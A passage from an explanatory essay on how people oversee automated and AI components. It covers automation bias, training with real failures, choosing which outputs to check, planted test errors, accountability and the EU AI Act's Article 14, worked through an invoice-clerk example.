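Warnings don't solve this problem, because a reviewer who knows that a component sometimes fails still doesn't know which output is wrong. In Qazi and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's errors misled doctors even though they had received AI training. In Skitka's study, advance explanations helped students handle wrong instructions but not unannounced events.

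Letting reviewers experience an aid's failures during training works better than only warning them that it can fail. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated life-support system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey warned some trainees that the aid could make mistakes and let others encounter wrong diagnoses during training. The second group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have. The main drawback of checking more is the time it takes. It need not lead reviewers to reject more good advice, because the system's readings also confirm correct diagnoses.

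Experiencing a failure during training seems to make reviewers more careful only about that kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who experienced missed alarms during training later monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors than those who only heard that failures might occur. They did not check the diagnoses any more carefully or make fewer commission errors. Similarly, a clerk who has seen the software misread amounts may still not check the bank account numbers.

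Trainers therefore need to include each important kind of failure. They also have to make failures far more common than in real work, which could teach trainees to distrust a good component. The benefit of training may fade after months without a failure, though test errors planted in ordinary work could renew it. Feedback on real mistakes might also help, as it seemed to in the experiment with silent programming defects.

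### How the changes compare

| Change | When the component is wrong | When it is right | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | No harm in the main test | Helps at first, but less with practice | Moderate |
| Confidence for each case | Helps if low confidence coincides with errors | Can save needless checks | Mixed |
| Visible system state | Should help if people notice it | Little cost if false alarms are rare | Mostly from accidents |
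| Persuasive explanations | People usually accept more errors | People accept more correct answers | Strong for non-experts |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Can reduce over-reliance | Effect unclear | Moderate, mainly from mazes |
| Answering first | Large gain for trainee teachers, none in the heart-sound trial | Possible small loss, and more work | Mixed |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Reduces over-reliance | Effect unclear | One experiment |
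| Warnings and ordinary practice | Little or no lasting gain | Effect unclear | Fairly strong |
| Training with real failures | More checking for the kind of failure experienced | More time spent checking | Small simulator experiments |

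## Choosing which steps people check, and who answers for missed errors

Most organisations have more output than their staff can check carefully. If managers don't choose what to leave unchecked, reviewers make that choice, usually by hurrying. A check is most valuable where an error is likely, would do a lot of harm, and couldn't be undone.

Suppose the invoice software produces 1,000 entries a day, 30 of them with errors. The clerk has time to check 100 well, and she catches 80% of the errors in those. The table divides the day's entries into three types, with invented figures. The last column multiplies the chance of an error by 0.8 and by the average loss.

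| Type of entry | Entries | Errors | Loss per escaped error | Loss prevented per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bank details for a supplier | 50 | 2 | £5,000 | £160 |
| Software reports low confidence | 100 | 15 | £100 | £12 |
| All others | 850 | 13 | £100 | £1.22 |

The next table compares four ways the clerk could spend the day, on the assumption that a hurried look at every entry would catch 10% of the errors.

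| What the clerk checks | Errors caught | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, in a hurry | 3 | £1,280 |
| 100 at random | 2.4 | £1,024 |
| The 100 low-confidence entries | 12 | £1,200 |
| The 50 with new bank details, then 50 with low confidence | 7.6 | £8,600 |

Checking only the low-confidence entries catches the most errors but prevents slightly less loss than checking every entry hurriedly, because it misses the two expensive errors. An office that judged its clerk by the number of errors she caught would therefore choose the policy that prevents less loss.

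The office can also use these figures to decide how much review to pay for. If a check costs £2, as in the earlier examples, the office should find someone to check the other 50 low-confidence entries, because each check would prevent a loss of £12. Checking the remaining 850 would cost more than it saved. Reviewing everything carefully makes sense only where even the safest-looking cases carry enough risk to justify a check, as they might with drug doses in a children's hospital.

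### When the component is confidently wrong

Sending only uncertain cases to a person works if the component is uncertain when it is wrong. Suppose a large supplier redesigns its invoices, and the software starts reading the customer number as the amount due, with 99% confidence. None of these entries reaches the clerk, who still catches 80% of the errors she is shown and sees nothing unusual in her queue.

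Random checks can reveal this kind of failure. If the clerk replaces ten of her low-confidence checks each day with ten random checks of the 850 other entries, the office prevents about £108 less in losses per day. With 50 random checks in a five-day week, she would find at least one error in about half of normal weeks. If the redesign raised the error rate among the 850 entries from 1.5% to 10%, she would find about four errors a week.

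At that rate, the extra errors would cost the office about £7,200 a day. Discovering the problem one week sooner would save enough to pay for more than a year of random checks. Random sampling catches few errors directly, but it is the only one of these policies that provides an estimate of the error rate among entries the component classifies as safe.

### Why an approval rate is not enough

Managers often judge reviewers by their approval rate because it is easy to collect. Suppose one clerk finds all 30 errors in 1,000 entries and approves the other 970. A second clerk who misses all 30 errors and rejects 30 correct entries has the same 97% approval rate.

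A change in the rate is also hard to interpret. The rate may rise because the component has improved or because the reviewer has stopped reading. Records of programmers approving AI agents' code have the same ambiguity.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that if oversight checks only whether someone approved an output, a reviewer can satisfy it by approving the output without examining it. He proposes recording, for each important choice, what would have led to the opposite decision. A clerk might note that she accepted a supplier's new bank account because the supplier confirmed it by telephone, and that she would otherwise have held the payment. An auditor could then call the supplier to check.

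Lumbroso gives the example of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' discretionary decisions differed by race among offenders with the same risk score. Nobody had to record reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only in a later statistical study. His examples of the method working come from his own projects, and he presents them as illustrations, not evidence. Writing reasons also takes time, and a busy clerk could paste in the same one every day.

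### Planting test errors

An organisation can measure the detection rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a fake image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the image was fake.

Planted errors also make wrong entries more common. If 1,000 entries contain five real errors, adding 20 false entries raises the share of wrong entries from 0.5% to about 2.5%. That should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

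The best evidence for this comes from Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments, in which volunteers searched pictures of luggage for targets. Several attempts to make the volunteers less ready to answer "nothing there" failed. Short practice periods with frequent targets and feedback on each answer did work, and the volunteers then kept up a good standard when targets were rare and they got no feedback. The experiments can't separate the effect of more frequent targets from the effect of feedback, so an office that plants errors should also tell its clerks which ones they missed.

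It is harder to show that planted images help screeners find real bombs, because real bombs are so rare. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Some testers hid items on their bodies, which planted images don't test, so the result doesn't measure X-ray screening alone. It does show that using planted images doesn't guarantee good detection at the checkpoint as a whole.

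Staff may learn to recognise the tests. A projected knife might have an unnaturally sharp outline, or the same false invoice might appear every month. Suppose clerks recognise half of the planted errors as tests and catch all of those, but catch only 50% of the rest. The measured detection rate would be 75%, but the clerks would catch only 50% of similar real errors.

The tests also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An office that planted wrong amounts would learn nothing about how well its clerks notice wrong bank details. The office also needs a reliable way to remove the false entries that clerks miss, or it will make payments on those entries.

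A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often a clerk catches mistakes. If she catches 16 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Monthly figures for a whole team will therefore usually be more informative than a ranking of individual clerks.

### Relying less on vigilance

Automatic checks can catch some errors without a human reviewer. If the software enters £8,100 and the purchase order is for £1,800, a rule that compares the two amounts can stop the payment, and it will work as well on the thousandth entry as on the first. The rule won't help if the purchase order is wrong too. The errors that get past automatic checks are likely to be harder for people to see, so a reviewer's detection rate may fall after an office adds these checks, even though fewer errors escape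 overall.

An organisation can also limit what a component can do. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from "action control", which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what actions it may take. For example, the invoice software might be allowed to prepare payments but not to change a supplier's bank details. Such a limit is most dependable when the bank enforces it, because software that malfunctions can also fail to follow its instructions.

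Delaying a payment reduces the loss from errors if someone uses the time to look for them; otherwise it only postpones the loss. Suppose the office holds the first payment to any new bank account for three days and asks the supplier to confirm the details. If this exposes 80% of the wrong accounts, and each costs £20 to correct, the average loss per error falls from £5,000 to about £1,000. Each of the clerk's checks on those entries then prevents an average loss of about £33 instead of £160.

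*The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, recommends requiring a person's explicit approval before an action that can't be undone, and recording who gave it and when. This is sensible advice about where to put a check, but requiring approval doesn't by itself make the check effective.

Periodically returning a task to people can restore their attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation watched an automated engine display while doing two other tasks by hand. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures. Some participants then took over the engine task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

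In an office, this could mean the clerk types in one batch of invoices a week without the software. She would keep her skill, as Bainbridge hoped plant operators would, and comparing her entries with the software's would reveal errors in both. But the experiment lasted less than two hours, so it can't show how often people would need to take over to stay attentive for years.

### Automating a step fully or not at all

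If people supervise partly reliable components badly, an organisation could avoid the problem by either automating each step completely or leaving it entirely to people. Whether that is better depends on how well people do the step alone and how well they review the component's output.

Suppose a clerk who types in every invoice gets 3% wrong, and software working alone gets 10% wrong. If she reviews the software's entries, catches 80% of its errors and spoils none of the correct ones, 2% are still wrong, so partial automation is more accurate than either typing or software alone. If she catches only 60%, 4% are still wrong, and she should go back to typing unless the time saved is worth the extra errors.

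Now suppose a new version of the software gets only 2% of entries wrong. The clerk catches half of its errors but also changes 2% of its correct entries into wrong ones. About 3% of entries are wrong after her review, so the office would do better to let the software work alone.

Removing an imperfect aid can also be a mistake, even when people rely on it too much. Students in Skitka's 1999 experiment, for example, did better overall with an imperfect monitoring aid than without one.

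An organisation can often decide case by case whether to automate the work fully or give it entirely to a person. An accounts office could pay routine invoices automatically and have a clerk set up every new bank account from the original documents. The clerk would then do the whole job, with no proposed answer to approve. Someone would still have to check a sample of the automatic payments, since full automation removes the people most likely to notice that conditions have changed.

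The case against partial automation is strongest where reviewers have no real chance to intervene. Reviewers who have two seconds to overrule a machine, or who see only the machine's summary of the evidence, will prevent few errors but may still take the blame for the ones they miss.

### Does accountability make people check?

Accountability may reduce reviewers' errors, depending on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), with 181 students using a flight simulator and an imperfect automated monitor. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed did not reduce errors.

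The result suggests that accountability directs people's effort towards whatever they expect to have to justify. If an office tells its clerks they are responsible for accuracy but asks them each week how many entries they processed, it is holding them accountable for speed. Even accountability for accuracy has limits. As the incentive model predicts, the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile grows as errors become rarer.

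In an earlier, less encouraging experiment, Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation did check it more, but this is a correlation found after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as responsible.

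The design of a system can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that accountability may erode if a computer diminishes its user's sense of moral agency and responsibility. If that is right, telling a clerk she is responsible for every payment may achieve little when the screen presents each one as already decided and gives her only a "continue" button.

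### Whether a second person helps

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) found no measurable benefit from a second person in an experiment with two-person crews. Yet many organisations respond to a serious error by requiring another person to sign off.

On average, participants missed about 31% of the events that the monitor did not announce and followed about 54% of the wrong instructions. If two people made these errors independently at the same rates, both would miss only about 10% of the events and both would follow about 29% of the wrong instructions. The crews' error rates were much higher than that, although 48 crews might be too few to detect a small benefit.

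How the crews worked may explain part of the result. According to Skitka, both members were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" could press the buttons, so the "co-pilot" could correct an error only by noticing it and speaking up in time. A related NASA simulation with professional crews also found automation bias, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against adding a second person to the same check than against having two separate checks. To make the checks independent, an office could have each clerk decide without seeing the other's answer, and perhaps give them different evidence. For example, one clerk could compare the entry with the scan while the other telephoned the supplier.

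### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

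Elish developed the idea from accidents, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France 447, and from their press coverage. After such accidents, the public may believe that the technology was sound and the operator failed, even when the design made the operator's mistake likely.

After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet Uber had removed several safeguards before the crash.

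The idea of a moral crumple zone explains why the blame was lopsided, but it does not excuse the driver for watching television. It is fairer to ask what a careful person with the same information, time and authority could have done, and then who decided how much of each the driver had.

In the invoice example, the best of the four policies still lets about 22 errors a day through. The clerk misses about two of them. The other 20 are in entries that never reach her, because a manager decided it wasn't worth paying someone to check them. That may be a sound decision, but the manager should answer for those errors.

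Approval records can clarify who is responsible for a missed error or make it harder to tell. According to tianpan.co, someone who approves a recommendation marked as low-confidence can't later put all the blame on the AI. That is reasonable if she had time to investigate. If she had only six seconds, a log with just her name and the time would make her look responsible for a decision she had little chance to consider. A useful record would also include what the screen showed her and how many other cases she had to handle that day.

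### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) extends this criticism from individual accidents to the law. He examined 41 policies and related documents on human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that advise judges on whom to release before trial. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may overrule the algorithm, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

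Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. The policies also allow governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes. Vendors and agencies can then shift the blame for errors to front-line staff.

He recommends requiring an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all, rather than leaving decisions to it. The agency would need evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights.

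One reply is that human review can be useful without being reliable. A reviewer who catches only half of an algorithm's errors still reduces the number of people harmed, provided she introduces fewer errors than she corrects. This answers the claim that oversight is useless, but not the claim that it legitimizes flawed algorithms. Suppose officials working alone get 4% of benefit claims wrong, and an oversight rule persuades their agency to adopt an algorithm that gets 10% wrong. If reviewers correct half of those errors and add none, 5% of claimants still get the wrong decision, which is more than before the agency adopted the algorithm.

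In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a more constructive reply. They accept that oversight can fail, introduce new errors, and give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they call oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

They also divide the work among at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, developers watch for a decline in the AI's accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can require the developers to retrain the AI. This arrangement suits errors that no single reviewer could see, such as a small bias against one group of patients. It overlaps considerably with Green's proposal, since both would have institutions do more and show that oversight works. The main difference is that Green wants the public to decide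 whether the system should be used at all.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in recruitment and education, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

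The article names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers remember that people may trust a system's output too much or accept it without thinking. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections, because learning about automation bias did not help Skitka's students notice unannounced events. The power to reverse an output should help more, but only if the overseer notices the error in time to reverse it.

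For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than the arrangement in the crew experiment because the checks must be separate. Two people who see the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake. The law also allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

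Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore keep using an older recruitment system without meeting Article 14, as long as the system's design did not change significantly.

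The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Those standards could answer part of Green's criticism. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which takes more than giving someone a stop button, but it sets no minimum error-detection rate and does not require developers to measure one. A standard that required tests with planted errors under a realistic workload would give regulators evidence of whether a system's overseers could catch its mistakes.
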